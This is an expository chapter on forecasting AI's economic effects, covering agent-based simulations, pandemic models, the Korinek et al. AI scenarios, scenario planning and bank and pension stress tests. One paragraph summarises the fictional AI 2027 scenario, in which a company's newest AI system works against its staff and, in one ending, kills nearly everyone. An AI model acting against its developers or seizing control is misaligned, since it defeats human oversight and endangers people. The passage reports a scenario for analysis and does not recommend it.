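Questions about AI's effects are also often conditional, and AI systems did markedly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around 2025, according to Astral Codex Ten. Language models have since done better on a related task. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, asked them to predict the effects of economic programmes from plans researchers wrote before their studies. Over 3,068 effects, the models did substantially better than forecasts of no effect or of the average effect in other papers. But the effects came from only 39 papers, and a programme that helps a few thousand people in a trial may work differently when a whole country adopts it.

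The legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that some limits on prediction will remain however good AI becomes. According to *Taking AI Ignorance Seriously*, The Regulatory Review's summary of his working paper, AI can't predict a coin flip because it would need too many precise measurements. Complex systems are even harder to predict, especially when they interact. For example, whether two people fall in love may depend on that morning's weather as well as on their childhoods. Sunstein concludes that AI, like the central planners Hayek criticised, will lack the data for such predictions.

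Sunstein grants that an AI that knew "everything about everything" might succeed, so his argument is about data, not intelligence. The argument is therefore strongest where small differences grow quickly, as with the hit songs in Salganik's experiment, and weaker where people haven't collected or combined the available data, because AI is good at combining data. He accepts that, with enough data, AI might give an accurate probability range even in a complex system, and that such ranges may narrow as AI improves, though he expects no meaningful narrowing for some questions.

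Sunstein's argument doesn't identify those questions in advance, but cheap AI forecasts could help researchers find them. A superforecaster team can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI firm charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes. Researchers could therefore ask thousands of questions at lead times from one month to several years, and measure how far ahead the forecasts show skill for each kind of question. They would still have to wait years for the outcomes of the long-range questions. If much better models still lost skill at the same lead time, that would support Sunstein's argument.

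The economists' median forecasts for 2030, 61.0% participation and 5% unemployment, imply an employment ratio of about 58%, or just under 56% if AI progress is rapid. Their combined 80% range for participation, 56.9% to 65.2%, would put the ratio between about 54% and 62% with unemployment still at 5%. The October 2026 ratio of 59.3% is within that range, so the survey supports expecting a modest fall but doesn't justify ruling out a rise.

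## Building a simulation and testing it against events

Economists who expect AI to cause a modest fall in employment rarely spell out the steps, but anyone who builds a simulation has to. In an agent-based model, many actors follow rules and interact, and their combined behaviour produces the overall outcome. Arthur's El Farol bar is an early example. Such a model can represent a situation that has never occurred, which makes it attractive for studying AI. But it can also match past events for the wrong reasons, so the best evidence for it is a correct prediction of something its builder had not yet seen.

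### A labour market with a thousand workers

Suppose a modeller simulates an imaginary town with 1,000 workers and 1,000 jobs. The workers and employers are her agents. Each month, employers lay off a fixed share of their workers at random and advertise the empty jobs. Everyone who was unemployed before the layoffs picks one vacancy at random and applies for it. Employers then hire one applicant for each vacancy that has any. The agents interact because each applicant's chance of getting a job depends on where the others apply.

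The town has a job for every worker, yet unemployment never disappears. If two people are looking and two jobs are open, half the time both apply for the same job and the other stays empty. With dozens of applicants and as many vacancies, about 63% of the vacancies get at least one applicant. Unemployment settles at the level where as many people find work each month as lose it. None of the rules sets this level, so it is emergent.

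The modeller now has to calibrate the model, which means choosing the numbers in its rules so that the results match data. If unemployment in the real town is 5%, 50 people are looking for work and about 32 of them find it each month. To keep unemployment at 5%, employers must lay off the same number each month, or 3.3% of the 950 people with jobs.

A second modeller thinks that job seekers get discouraged and only half of them apply in any month. In his version, about 39% of vacancies are filled, and a layoff rate of 2.1% produces the same 5% unemployment. The unemployment record can't show which modeller is right. But suppose AI eliminates 100 of the occupied jobs overnight and creates 100 new ones elsewhere in the town:

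| Unemployment after | 0 months | 1 month | 2 months | 3 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone applies every month | 15.0% | 8.3% | 6.1% | 5.4% |
| Half apply every month | 15.0% | 10.9% | 8.4% | 7.0% |

Data on how long people search for work would distinguish between the two versions, because 63% of the unemployed find a job each month in the first and 39% in the second. Neither version can show whether AI permanently lowers employment, because both modellers assumed that AI creates as many jobs as it eliminates.

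### Three tests of rising severity

The easiest test is whether a simulation reproduces known regularities, such as unemployment rising when vacancies fall. Agent-based models of whole economies have mostly had to pass only this test, according to *Economic forecasting with an agent-based model* (Poledna, Miess and colleagues, 2023). The test rules out some models, but modellers know the regularities in advance and can adjust a model's rules until it reproduces them.

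Fitting actual figures from the past is harder. *Data-Driven Economic Agent-Based Models* (2024) describes an early success, a 1974 model by Bergmann that could match US economic statistics from 1967 to 1970. But a good fit is weak evidence for a model with many adjustable numbers, because they can be tuned to match many different sets of data.

More data of the same kind may not help, because different mechanisms can produce the same totals. Koenen, Balvert and colleagues (2021), in *Forecasting the spread of SARS-CoV-2 is inherently ambiguous*, found several sets of assumptions about the COVID-19 virus that all gave realistic numbers of deaths and intensive-care patients. But they gave very different estimates of how many people had been infected and were now immune. A government that chose among them by their fit to deaths could have badly misjudged how many people were still at risk.

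The hardest of the three tests is to beat a simple benchmark on data not used to build the model. This is the skill test used for other forecasts, and it identifies models that only fit one period of history.

### Eight million simulated Austrians

Poledna and colleagues applied this third test to their model of the Austrian economy. The model simulates each of the country's 8.8 million people, along with firms in 62 industries, a government and a bank. Firms and households follow rules of thumb, and most of the numbers in those rules come directly from census data, tax statistics and input-output tables, which record how much each industry buys from every other. This leaves far fewer numbers to adjust freely.

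They started the model from 39 quarters between 2010 and 2019, ran it 500 times from each for up to three years ahead, and averaged the runs. They compared the forecasts with those of four other models. A vector autoregression (VAR) predicts several economic series together from the latest values of all of them. A vector error correction model (VECM) also includes long-run relations between the series. A DSGE model, the standard type at central banks, describes households and firms that plan ahead optimally. In the simplest benchmark, AR(1), growth keeps a fixed share of last quarter's deviation from its average, as in the growth series discussed earlier.

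The table shows the results for GDP. A plus sign means a smaller error than the benchmark's.

| Lead time | AR(1) error, % of GDP | Simulation against VAR | Simulation against AR(1) | DSGE against AR(1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 quarter | 0.5 | −13.0% | +1.7% | +1.1% |
| 2 quarters | 0.8 | +4.3% | −1.8% | −5.7% |
| 4 quarters | 1.3 | +25.6% | −5.5% | −8.2% |
| 8 quarters | 2.1 | +46.0% | −3.4% | −2.0% |
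| 12 quarters | 2.9 | +49.2% | −2.7% | +3.7% |

At three years, the simulation's error was half the VAR's, but the VAR was a weak benchmark. Its error was 5.8%, twice that of AR(1), and the VECM's error was about 65% lower than the VAR's. The simulation did not improve on AR(1). None of the differences in the table is statistically significant, which is unsurprising with 39 overlapping forecasts. The simulated people and firms form their expectations with AR(1) rules, which may partly explain why the simulation and AR(1) performed so similarly.

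Also, nobody could have made these forecasts at the time, because Poledna and colleagues used revised data and Austria's input-output tables appear four to five years late.

In another comparison, they gave the models the actual future paths of exports, imports and government consumption. The simple benchmark's error at three years fell from 2.9% to 1.4%. The simulation's error was about 12% lower than that, though the difference was again not significant. Knowing what would happen to trade and public spending therefore reduced the error much more than the choice of model did. The simulation also shows which industries grow and who buys from them, while AR(1) gives only one number for GDP.

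Even success on unseen data doesn't show that a simulation's rules are right. In *Macroeconomic Forecasting from Input-Output Tables Alone*, Jaraiz (2026) forecast Austria's economic growth one year ahead using about 2,000 simulated workers instead of millions of people. The agents form no expectations, and firms open where demand is unmet and close when they run out of money. Almost all the data come from a single input-output table. The average error over nine years was 1.22 percentage points, close to the International Monetary Fund's usual error of about 1.3 points for rich countries.

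Jaraiz also reports an error of only 0.42 points for five "non-crisis" years, slightly smaller than that of a leading Austrian institute, but no forecaster knows in advance which years those will be. When applied to Germany and France with the same rules, the model overestimated German growth by 3.7 points a year on average and French growth by 2.8. Testing a model in several countries is an easy way to find such faults. *Forecasting Macroeconomic Dynamics using a Calibrated Data-Driven Agent-based Model* (2024) extended Poledna's approach to 38 countries and added a housing market, among other things. In its example for Austria from 2015 to 2018, the new model predicted consumption well, but neither model predicted investment well.

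### A forecast of the UK lockdown

Simulations should have a bigger advantage when an economy suffers a shock with no precedent in the data. *In and out of lockdown* (Pichler, Pangallo and colleagues, 2021) reports a forecast, released on 21 May 2020, that UK GDP in the second quarter would be 21.5% lower than at the end of 2019. The first official estimate of the fall was 22.1%. The median forecast by other institutions that month was 16.6%, and the Bank of England expected 30%.

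Their model is closely related to agent-based models, with one representative firm for each of 55 industries and a single representative household. Each day, firms hire or lay off workers, order supplies, and produce as much as their staff and stocks allow. It was difficult to decide what happens when a supply runs out. Pichler and colleagues had industry analysts rate which inputs each industry could do without for two months, which avoided two unrealistic assumptions. If inputs were freely interchangeable, a steelworks could replace iron with restaurant meals, and if every industry needed all its usual inputs in fixed proportions, closing restaurants would shut down steelworks, because steel companies buy meals for staff and clients.

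They later investigated how much of their success was luck, which few forecasters do. They reran the model with 30 combinations of six versions of the lockdown and five assumptions about inputs. Most forecasts of total output were too high or too low by up to about ten percentage points, and two overestimated the fall by about 30 points. The original forecast of total output was about as accurate as any version built with hindsight.

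Pichler and colleagues made one fortunate choice when they based their list of industries that could stay open on the Italian government's. The UK never ordered most of its factories to close, but many British firms closed anyway, so the Italian list described their behaviour better than British law did. With the UK's actual rules, the model predicted a fall that was 8 to 12 points too small under every assumption about inputs except the strictest.

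The accurate total also hid large errors for individual industries. The original forecast missed these by 13.5 points on average, so errors in opposite directions must have largely cancelled out. The version that Pichler and colleagues chose for closer study put car makers at 63% of their normal output, when the actual figure was just over 20%, and airlines at about 50%, when the actual figure was 3%.

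Other details are harder to attribute to luck. Lockdown rules hardly affected public administration or a group of scientific and technical services, yet the model correctly predicted that only the scientific and technical services would shrink, because their business customers were cutting orders. It also predicted that cement and similar materials would recover once builders went back to work. These results depend on the links between industries, which the model was built to represent.

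### What central banks use such models for

Jaraiz mentions two projects that build on the work of Poledna and colleagues, the Bank of Canada's agent-based model CANVAS and a software package at the Bank of Italy. *BeforeIT.jl* (2025) describes the Italian package, which makes the Austrian model available as open code. The paper cites, among others, a study of how lending rules affect the UK housing market and studies of the economic effects of migration and heat stress.

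These are questions about what would happen if a rule or a condition changed. A statistical model fitted to past data is poorly suited to them, for the reason Lucas gave, while a simulation at least makes its assumptions about people's reactions visible. But a central bank may have a model without using it to set interest rates, and the model's results may be inaccurate.

### Scenarios and forecasts in the COVID-19 pandemic

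The best-known simulation of the pandemic appeared in Report 9, which Neil Ferguson and colleagues at Imperial College London published on 16 March 2020. In their model, simulated people infect one another at home, at school, at work and elsewhere. It projected about 510,000 deaths in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody took any measures or changed their behaviour, which the team called unlikely. With measures to slow the epidemic without stopping it, the British figure was still about 250,000.

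The UK locked down a week later, so the condition behind the projection of 510,000 deaths was never met, and the actual death toll can't show whether that projection was right. *Infectious disease modeling for public health practice* (2025) separates forecasts, which predict what cases and deaths will be, from scenarios. As with the Ebola projections, a fair test would rerun the model with the measures people actually took.

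How people react can matter a great deal. In *Inherently high uncertainty in predicting the time evolution of epidemics*, Park, Kim and Lee (2021) changed a standard epidemic model so that people became slightly more careful as the disease spread. This delayed the peak by up to 50%.

In *The impact of uncertainty on predictions of the CovidSim epidemiological code* (2021), Edeling and colleagues examined CovidSim, the code behind Report 9. They found that 19 of its 940 inputs affected the results most. The relative uncertainty in the results was up to about three times the uncertainty in these inputs, so a 10% uncertainty in the inputs could produce a 30% uncertainty in the predicted deaths. The model's results also differed substantially from the recorded deaths. They concluded that varying the inputs is not enough, because the assumed scenario and the model's structure, like the rule for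 the fish pond, may also be wrong.

The CDC and a university laboratory set up the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub in April 2020 to collect real forecasts of the epidemic. By May 2022 it had forecasts from 110 models, according to *The United States COVID-19 Forecast Hub dataset*. Each team could use any method, and the hub combined the latest forecasts every week. *Evaluation of individual and ensemble probabilistic forecasts of COVID-19 mortality* (Cramer, Ray and colleagues, 2022) scored 27 of the models on their forecasts of weekly deaths. About two thirds beat a naive baseline. The error 20 weeks ahead was three to five times the error one week ahead.

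The combined forecast was the most consistently accurate. Combining forecasts helps when the models err in different directions. If one predicts 900 deaths, another predicts 1,200 and the true number is 1,000, their average misses by 50. Combining doesn't help with errors that all the models share, such as leaving out a new variant.

The US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub looked further ahead, from three months to two years, by assuming some of the conditions in advance. *Redefining pandemic preparedness*, a workshop report, explains that each round usually varied two drivers of the epidemic, such as the vaccination rate and the arrival of a new variant, and several teams simulated every scenario. *Evaluation of the US COVID-19 Scenario Modeling Hub for informing pandemic response* (Howerton, Contamin and colleagues, 2023) compared the scenarios with events and found that the assumptions stayed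 close to reality for 22 weeks on average before an unexpected variant invalidated them. While the assumptions held, the combined projections were more reliable than any single model, and their ranges contained the outcome about as often as they should.

A projection can fail because the scenario's conditions did not hold, or because the model was wrong about what would happen under them. People often confuse these two failures, and this evaluation separates them. Projections of AI's effects usually come with conditions too, and recording them precisely lets people tell later which kind of failure occurred.

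### Simulations with language models as agents

In the models described so far, a programmer writes every rule. Since 2023, researchers have also built simulations in which a language model simulates each person. The model receives a description of the person, such as a 52-year-old bookkeeper with a mortgage, and a record of earlier events. It then generates the person's next action. These agents can argue, plan and react to situations for which nobody wrote a rule, which seems to answer the old criticism that the people in agent-based models are too simple.

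*Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviewed this work and found that it has done little about the other old criticism, the lack of testing. Many studies checked only whether the agents' behaviour looked believable. Even the most rigorous ones did not adequately show that the simulation was accurate enough for its purpose. A believable conversation between simulated employers, for example, does not show that they hire a realistic number of people.

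Larooij and Törnberg argue that language models may even make testing harder. A modeller can rarely find out why an agent made a particular choice, so when the simulation goes wrong, she doesn't know which rule to change. The models also tend to exaggerate stereotypes of social groups. And, as with forecasts of past events, their training data may already include what happened. If agents in a simulated financial crisis withdraw their savings, the language model may just be repeating accounts of 2008.

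The models available in 2026 are much more capable than those in the studies Larooij and Törnberg reviewed. Language models' success in Vivalt's test on economic programmes suggests that they can partly predict how people respond to a change. It doesn't show that a simulation of thousands of people who also respond to one another would produce the right totals. Small biases that all the agents share would not average out, and feedback could enlarge them.

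### How far to trust a simulation

Doyne Farmer, a complexity scientist who worked on the UK lockdown forecast, has long argued for agent-based models. In 2009 he and the economist Duncan Foley wrote that producing useful economic forecasts with such models might be possible in principle, but would be as large an undertaking as climate modelling (quoted in *Developing a Unified Agent-Based Modeling Framework for Forecasting and Policy Analysis*). In the 38-country study, published in 2024, Farmer and his colleagues claimed that the models had moved from reproducing regularities to forecasting actual figures, sometimes as well as standard models or better.

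The case for simulations is strongest in a crisis. Hommes and Poledna point out in *Forecasting economic crises* that economists usually solve standard models by assuming that the economy stays near a steady state, which suppresses the feedback loops that cause crises. A simulation can keep those loops. It can also use information about a new event that isn't in past growth data, such as which industries a government has just closed.

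The argument against detailed models is that every added detail is one more thing to get wrong. *When the Best Pandemic Models are the Simplest* compares a simple epidemic model with a more detailed one. Reasonable changes to the detailed model's extra inputs changed its results more than switching to the simple model did. The Austrian results also count against complexity, since a model with millions of simulated people forecast GDP no better than a one-line rule.

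Both arguments fit the record. In ordinary times, a simple rule predicts the total as well as a simulation does and takes far less work. A simulation can do better when a known shock hits an economy with measured links. AI's spread through the economy only partly meets those conditions. Pichler and colleagues knew when the lockdown had begun and could estimate who was unable to work, but nobody has a reliable list of the tasks that firms will have handed to AI by 2030. A simulation can calculate the consequences of such a list, but errors in the list will carry over into the results.

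### A checklist for simulations of AI's effects

1. Find out which results the modeller assumed. If the number of jobs is fixed, the simulation can't show that AI leaves employment unchanged. The same goes for a model that has no way to create new occupations and then predicts mass unemployment.
2. Ask where the numbers in the rules came from. Measured numbers are better than numbers chosen to make the model fit, and a model with more adjustable numbers than independent facts to match has barely been tested.
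3. Look for a forecast published before the outcome was known. If there is none, check that the modeller held back some data, and that those data would have been available at the time.
4. Compare the error with that of a simple rule, such as no change or the long-run average. Beating another complicated model may only show that the other model was poor.
5. Check the parts as well as the total. A correct national figure built from large errors in every industry is a poor guide to which workers need help.
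6. See whether the modeller varied the inputs, and not only the random draws. *Simulation of the COVID-19 epidemic on the social network of Slovenia* did both, changing the disease's assumed characteristics at the start of each run. A second model built on different rules is better still.
7. Ask whether the agents can change what they do. Workers retrain, firms reorganise and legislators respond, and a simulation that leaves this out describes a society that doesn't adapt.
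8. Write down the conditions under which the result is supposed to hold, and how anyone will know whether they were met.

The simulation of automation by del Rio-Chanona and colleagues has not yet been tested on unseen data, which is the third test. Because it holds the number of jobs constant, it can't predict the employment ratio for December 2030 or justify narrowing the range from the economists' survey. It is more useful for studying how much unemployment would temporarily rise if AI shifted demand between occupations faster than workers could change occupations.

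## Writing scenarios and running stress tests

When nobody can know a simulation's inputs, analysts can still choose several plausible sets of inputs and work out what would follow from each. A scenario is a consistent account of one way the future could go. A stress test calculates how an institution would fare under a severe but possible shock. Because neither needs a probability, both remain usable when forecasts carry little information, but neither can be given a Brier score afterwards.

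### From a decision to a set of futures

Scenario planners start from a decision. Suppose a state government has to decide in 2027 how much training to fund for office workers who lose their jobs. Its planners list the drivers, meaning developments outside the government's control that could change the right answer, and sort them by importance and uncertainty. The ageing of the workforce is important but almost certain, so it belongs in every scenario. Two drivers that are both important and uncertain are how fast firms adopt AI and whether it mostly helps office workers or replaces them. Combining them gives four futures:

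| | AI mostly helps workers | AI mostly replaces workers |
|---|---|---|
| Slow adoption | Few people lose their jobs, and existing courses are enough | A small, steady flow of people need long courses to enter other occupations |
| Fast adoption | Most people keep their jobs but need short courses in new tools | Many people lose their jobs at once, and there are too few courses and too few vacancies |

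The planners then check each future for contradictions. If AI is quickly replacing clerks, for example, firms can't also be hiring more of them unless demand for clerical work has grown even faster. Next, they work out how many training places each future would require.

Finally, scenario writers name early signs, which are observations more likely in one future than in the others. Rising unemployment is a poor sign that AI is replacing workers, because a recession would also cause it. A fall in clerical jobs at firms that use AI, but not at similar firms that don't, would be a better sign.

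### How one model turns AI progress into unemployment

Economists can also write scenarios as equations. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the research institute of the AI company Anthropic, describes three futures for the United States without assigning them probabilities. Its model divides workers into two groups, and AI directly affects the work of only one of them, cognitive workers. They hold 62% of jobs and work in management, professional, sales and office occupations.

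| Assumption for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the economy's tasks that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of the work on those tasks that uses AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain where people use it | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces the worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New tasks for people per 100 automated | 50 | 25 | 0 |

Multiplying the first two rows gives the share of all tasks done with AI: 4%, 12% or 30%. Korinek and colleagues then use the same kind of productivity formula as Acemoglu. In the substantial scenario, productivity rises by about 3%, which is 0.12 × 0.45 (the productivity gain in logarithms) × 0.6 (labour's share of income). GDP rises much more, by 8.3%, mainly because firms also invest in more capital.

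In the extreme scenario, labour's share of income falls from 60% to 45%. AI does 27% of the tasks people used to do (90% of 30%). If spending on those tasks stayed the same, 16 percentage points of national income would move from workers to the owners of capital. But AI makes the tasks cheaper, and in the model their share of total spending then falls by about a third. Capital therefore gains 11 points, which reduces labour's share to 49%. The demand for computers and other capital also raises the return on capital, which lowers labour's share by another four points.

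Unemployment arises because wages and workers adjust slowly. Firms need fewer cognitive workers, but each year the wage moves only halfway to the level that would keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Those people then have trouble finding other work, because their search outside cognitive occupations is only 17% as effective as within them in normal times, and 4% as effective in the extreme scenario.

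| At the start of 2030 | Without AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP compared with no AI | | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour's share of income | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Cognitive wage compared with no AI | | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Other workers' wage compared with no AI | | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
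| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The 11.9% unemployment figure for the extreme scenario depends heavily on how fast wages adjust, which economists don't agree on. If cognitive wages adjusted at once, unemployment would be 3.1%, but those wages would be 42% lower than without AI. If they closed a tenth of the gap each year, unemployment would be 15.2%. Forecasts that assume the same AI capabilities in 2030 could therefore differ by 12 points on unemployment because of their wage assumptions.

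The extreme scenario is not a worst case, because the model leaves out recessions, financial crises, politics and catastrophes. In the model, workers who lose their jobs don't cut their spending in a way that causes further job losses, and nobody gives up looking for work. Robots don't improve fast enough to threaten the manual jobs that are supposed to absorb office workers, and better AI doesn't speed up automation by advancing research.

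Korinek and colleagues' scenarios differ in how quickly AI advances and how disruptive it is for workers, but both increase together, so the set leaves out fast AI that mostly helps workers and slower AI that mostly replaces them. One footnote describes a case with the substantial scenario's AI capabilities, adoption and productivity gains, but in which 90% of AI use replaces workers, no new tasks appear, displaced workers have as much trouble finding jobs as in the extreme scenario, and capital is hard to expand. GDP is then 7.2% higher than without AI, but workers' total income is lower by 4.3% of GDP. Their total income hardly changes in the extreme scenario, so less capable AI can be worse for workers as a group. Readers can try other combinations in the online tool that accompanies the paper, Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*.

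AI's share of the economy's tasks could also be an early sign of which scenario is unfolding. All three scenarios start from the same estimate for mid-2026, about 1.4%, and almost all of the divergence comes after 2027. Based on the paper's curves, the share will be about 2.2%, 3.9% or 7.5% at the start of 2028, depending on the scenario. But the starting value is uncertain. Korinek and colleagues assumed that people used AI for 10% of the work it could affect, because the share of firms using AI, 18% in late 2025, overstates how much work they do with it. If they had used 18%, the estimate for mid-2026 would have been 2.5%, already above the modest scenario's figure for the start of 2028.

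### Stories and maps

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, is told mostly month by month. A fictional company called OpenBrain uses AI to speed up its own research, and Chinese spies steal one of its models. By late 2027, OpenBrain's staff have evidence that their newest system is working against them. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other, the company slows down and a small group of people ends up with enormous power.

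Korinek and colleagues name *AI 2027* as a comparison for their extreme scenario, but the story covers much that their model omits, including theft, politics and decisions by a few people under pressure. It also includes the feedback from AI research to AI progress. But a reader can't change one assumption in the story and recalculate the ending. A long story is also improbable as a whole, even if each step is likely. If each of ten steps has an 80% chance given the steps before it, the chance that all ten happen is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%.

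Kilian proposes to study structural risks by combining scenario mapping, simulation and exploratory foresight to track how AI and institutions change each other. In one feedback loop he describes, AI systems tend to recommend the easiest or most usual choice, people follow the recommendation, and the result becomes an input for the next recommendation. Over time, people could come to consider fewer choices.

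A planner who maps this loop can ask which links are least certain. Two candidates are whether later AI systems learn from decisions that earlier ones influenced and whether officials still decide some cases without AI. Combining these two drivers could give four futures, like the set for training. The map has no amounts or dates, so it is more useful for finding a loop than for estimating its strength. A simulation could include the amounts if someone measured them.

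Kilian also gives a historical reason to be careful about what a scenario treats as fixed. Before the First World War, he writes, all sides considered unrestricted submarine warfare unthinkable, but once Germany began it, the others followed. If every scenario assumed that all governments keep people in control of their weapons, the set would leave out the possibility of a similar change.

### Whether scenarios improve judgement

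Scenario planning owes much of its reputation to the oil company Shell. In the early 1970s its planners described a future in which oil-producing countries sharply raised prices, and Shell was better prepared than most of its competitors when that happened in 1973. This is weak evidence that scenario planning works, because companies seldom publicise scenarios that turned out to be useless.

Experiments have found that detailed stories can distort people's sense of what is likely. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters to estimate the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in the coming year. Another group estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. The second scenario can't be more likely than the first, because it includes the first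 and adds an invasion. But on average, forecasters gave the second scenario a 0.47% chance and the first 0.14%.

In *Expert Political Judgment*, Tetlock had experts imagine several futures for Canada or Japan in detail. Afterwards, their probabilities for the possible outcomes added up to more than 100%. The effect was strongest among experts open to many points of view, who were usually the better forecasters. Experts who work through scenarios should therefore check that their probabilities add up to 100%.

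Phadnis, Caplice and colleagues (2015) found more encouraging results in field experiments with experts judging long-range transport investments. Using several scenarios did not raise or lower the experts' confidence overall. They rated an investment higher after a scenario in which it was useful and lower after one in which it wasn't, and they became more likely to choose flexible options. This suggests that scenarios are better for showing how a plan could fail than for improving estimates of the odds.

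A set of scenarios can also cover too narrow a range, as the US Social Security Administration's did for interest rates. When three scenarios run from low to high, many readers take the middle one as the forecast. For this reason, Peter Schwartz, who led scenario planning at Shell in the 1980s, advised against using three.

It is easy to make this mistake with the three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues. They also surveyed 10,980 US adults and put the answers into their model. The median result, with GDP 8.6% higher and unemployment of 4.6%, was close to the substantial scenario. This shows only what people expect and doesn't confirm the scenario. Expectations also varied widely: about 30% thought AI would save no time even on tasks that suit it, while 49% thought it would at least halve the time. Peter McCrory, a co-author, told Axios that the scenarios "are not predetermined" (*New research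 sketches out how AI might reshape the economy*, 2026). Single stories can mislead in the same way. When *AI 2027* came out, its authors considered 2027 the most likely single year for its main events, but several of them thought those events would probably come later.

### The parts of a stress test

A stress test has three parts. The shock is the event, the transmission is how it reaches the institution, and the pass mark is the level, fixed in advance, that the institution must stay above.

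A shock often gets worse as it spreads. Shares in AI companies fell sharply in July 2026. The Bank of England found that investors had made the fall worse by unwinding overstretched positions and reducing their debts, according to The Straits Times' *AI valuations could see 'sharper correction', Bank of England warns*.

For example, a hypothetical fund might own shares worth 100, bought with 20 of its own money and 80 of borrowed money. Its lenders let it hold shares worth at most five times its own money. If share prices fall by 5%, its shares are worth 95 and its own money shrinks to 15. It may now hold only 75, so it has to sell shares worth 20. Those sales push prices down further, which forces other funds to sell too. The Bank reported that the shock in July did not spread to core markets. A stress test could estimate how large a shock would have to be to spread that far.

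### Testing a pension programme

The same method works for a public programme that depends on wages. For example, a pension programme might collect a 12% tax on all labour income in an economy with a GDP of 1,000. Labour income is 600, so the tax brings in 72 a year. Pensions cost 70, and the programme has a reserve of 60. It passes the test if it can pay full pensions for four years after the shock.

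The shock is a fall in labour's share of income from 60% to 45%, as in the extreme scenario. For any given GDP, labour income is then a quarter lower, and so is the tax revenue. Whether the programme passes depends on what happens to GDP:

| Case | GDP | Labour income | Tax revenue | Pensions | Balance per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No shock | 1,000 | 600 | 72.0 | 70.0 | +2.0 |
| Labour share 45%, no extra growth | 1,000 | 450 | 54.0 | 70.0 | −16.0 |
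| Labour share 45%, GDP 32.4% higher | 1,324 | 596 | 71.5 | 70.0 | +1.5 |
| The same, with pensions that follow the average wage | 1,324 | 596 | 71.5 | 76.8 | −5.3 |
| AI that replaces workers but adds less to output | 1,072 | 557 | 66.8 | 70.0 | −3.2 |

Without extra growth, the reserve runs out after three years and nine months, and the programme fails the test. With GDP about a third higher, tax revenue is almost unchanged, because 45% of 1,324 is nearly the same as 60% of 1,000. But if pensions rise with the average wage, which is 9.7% higher in the extreme scenario, the programme runs a deficit despite the boom. It still passes, because the reserve would last about 11 years. In the last row, which uses the figures from the footnote by Korinek and colleagues, the reserve would last almost 19 years.

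In their model, a large fall in labour's share usually comes with strong growth, so a fall without growth may be unlikely. A stress test should still include that case if it is possible, because the programme's survival depends on growth. The test also leaves out timing. If the labour share fell two years before GDP rose, the programme would have to cover the gap from its reserve.

A reverse stress test starts from failure and looks for causes. This programme fails if it loses more than 15 a year, because its reserve of 60 then lasts less than four years. That happens if taxable labour income falls below about 458, which brings tax revenue below 55. A single shock that large would be extraordinary, but several smaller ones could combine. Suppose labour's share falls to 52%, a recession cuts GDP by 3%, and a tenth of pay moves into forms the tax doesn't reach, such as company shares. Taxable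 labour income is then 1,000 × 0.97 × 0.52 × 0.9, or 454, and the programme fails. A test of the labour share alone would have missed this combination. Once it knows of the risk, the government can extend the tax to cover pay in shares before any shock arrives.

### The record of bank stress tests

Banks have the longest record with stress tests, and it is mixed. In 2009 the US authorities tested the 19 largest American bank groups and told ten of them to raise a combined $75 billion or so in capital. The test helped restore confidence, but even its "more adverse" scenario assumed average unemployment of only 8.9% in 2009, below the actual rate of 9.3%.

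The success of stress tests is hard to measure, because a bank that fails one has to raise more capital, which makes it less likely to collapse. Banks that passed and then collapsed provide clearer evidence.

The Franco-Belgian bank Dexia passed the European stress test of July 2011 with a core capital ratio of 10.4% after the simulated shock, above the required 5%. By October, governments had to rescue it and break it up. The test measured its capital, but Dexia ran into trouble because it depended on short-term loans that lenders stopped renewing.

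The American mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also passed their regulator's stress test until shortly before the government took control of them in September 2008. *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing* (Frame, Gerardi and Willen, 2015) found that the regulator had never updated the estimates in the test's model and that house prices did not fall far enough in the test's scenario.

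Silicon Valley Bank collapsed in March 2023, after its long-term bonds lost value as interest rates rose and depositors withdrew $42 billion in a single day. It was not due to take the Federal Reserve's stress test until 2024, and the test might not have caught its problems anyway. The Federal Reserve's severe scenario for 2022 was a deep recession with very low interest rates, in which those bonds would have gained value.

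These institutions failed because of shocks that the scenario left out or made too mild, or because shocks spread in ways the test didn't measure. A pass therefore shows only that an institution could survive the shock the testers chose, if their model is right about how it would spread. Reverse tests are less likely to omit or understate a shock, because they don't begin with a chosen one, but testers still have to imagine what could cause a failure.

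### Tests for AI in finance

The House of Commons Treasury Committee's *Artificial intelligence in financial services* (January 2026) recommended that the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) run AI-specific stress tests to prepare firms for market shocks. Neither was running any at the time, according to Regulation Tomorrow's *House of Commons Treasury Committee report on AI in financial services* (2026). The committee worried that AI trading systems would make similar decisions in a crisis and amplify herd behaviour, as FStech's *Treasury Committee demands AI stress tests as finance sector risks crisis* explains.

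Sarah Breeden, the Bank's deputy governor for financial stability, replied in April with *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She agreed that stress tests are valuable for understanding AI's risks but rejected the committee's charge that the Bank was taking a "wait and see" approach. She said the Bank would use scenario analysis to bring AI into its existing stress tests, but she didn't promise a separate AI test. The Bank was also working with other countries on simulations of when AI trading agents might herd. The FCA's reply described other work, such as helping firms experiment with AI, but Regulation Tomorrow's summary, *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026), lists no commitment to AI stress tests.

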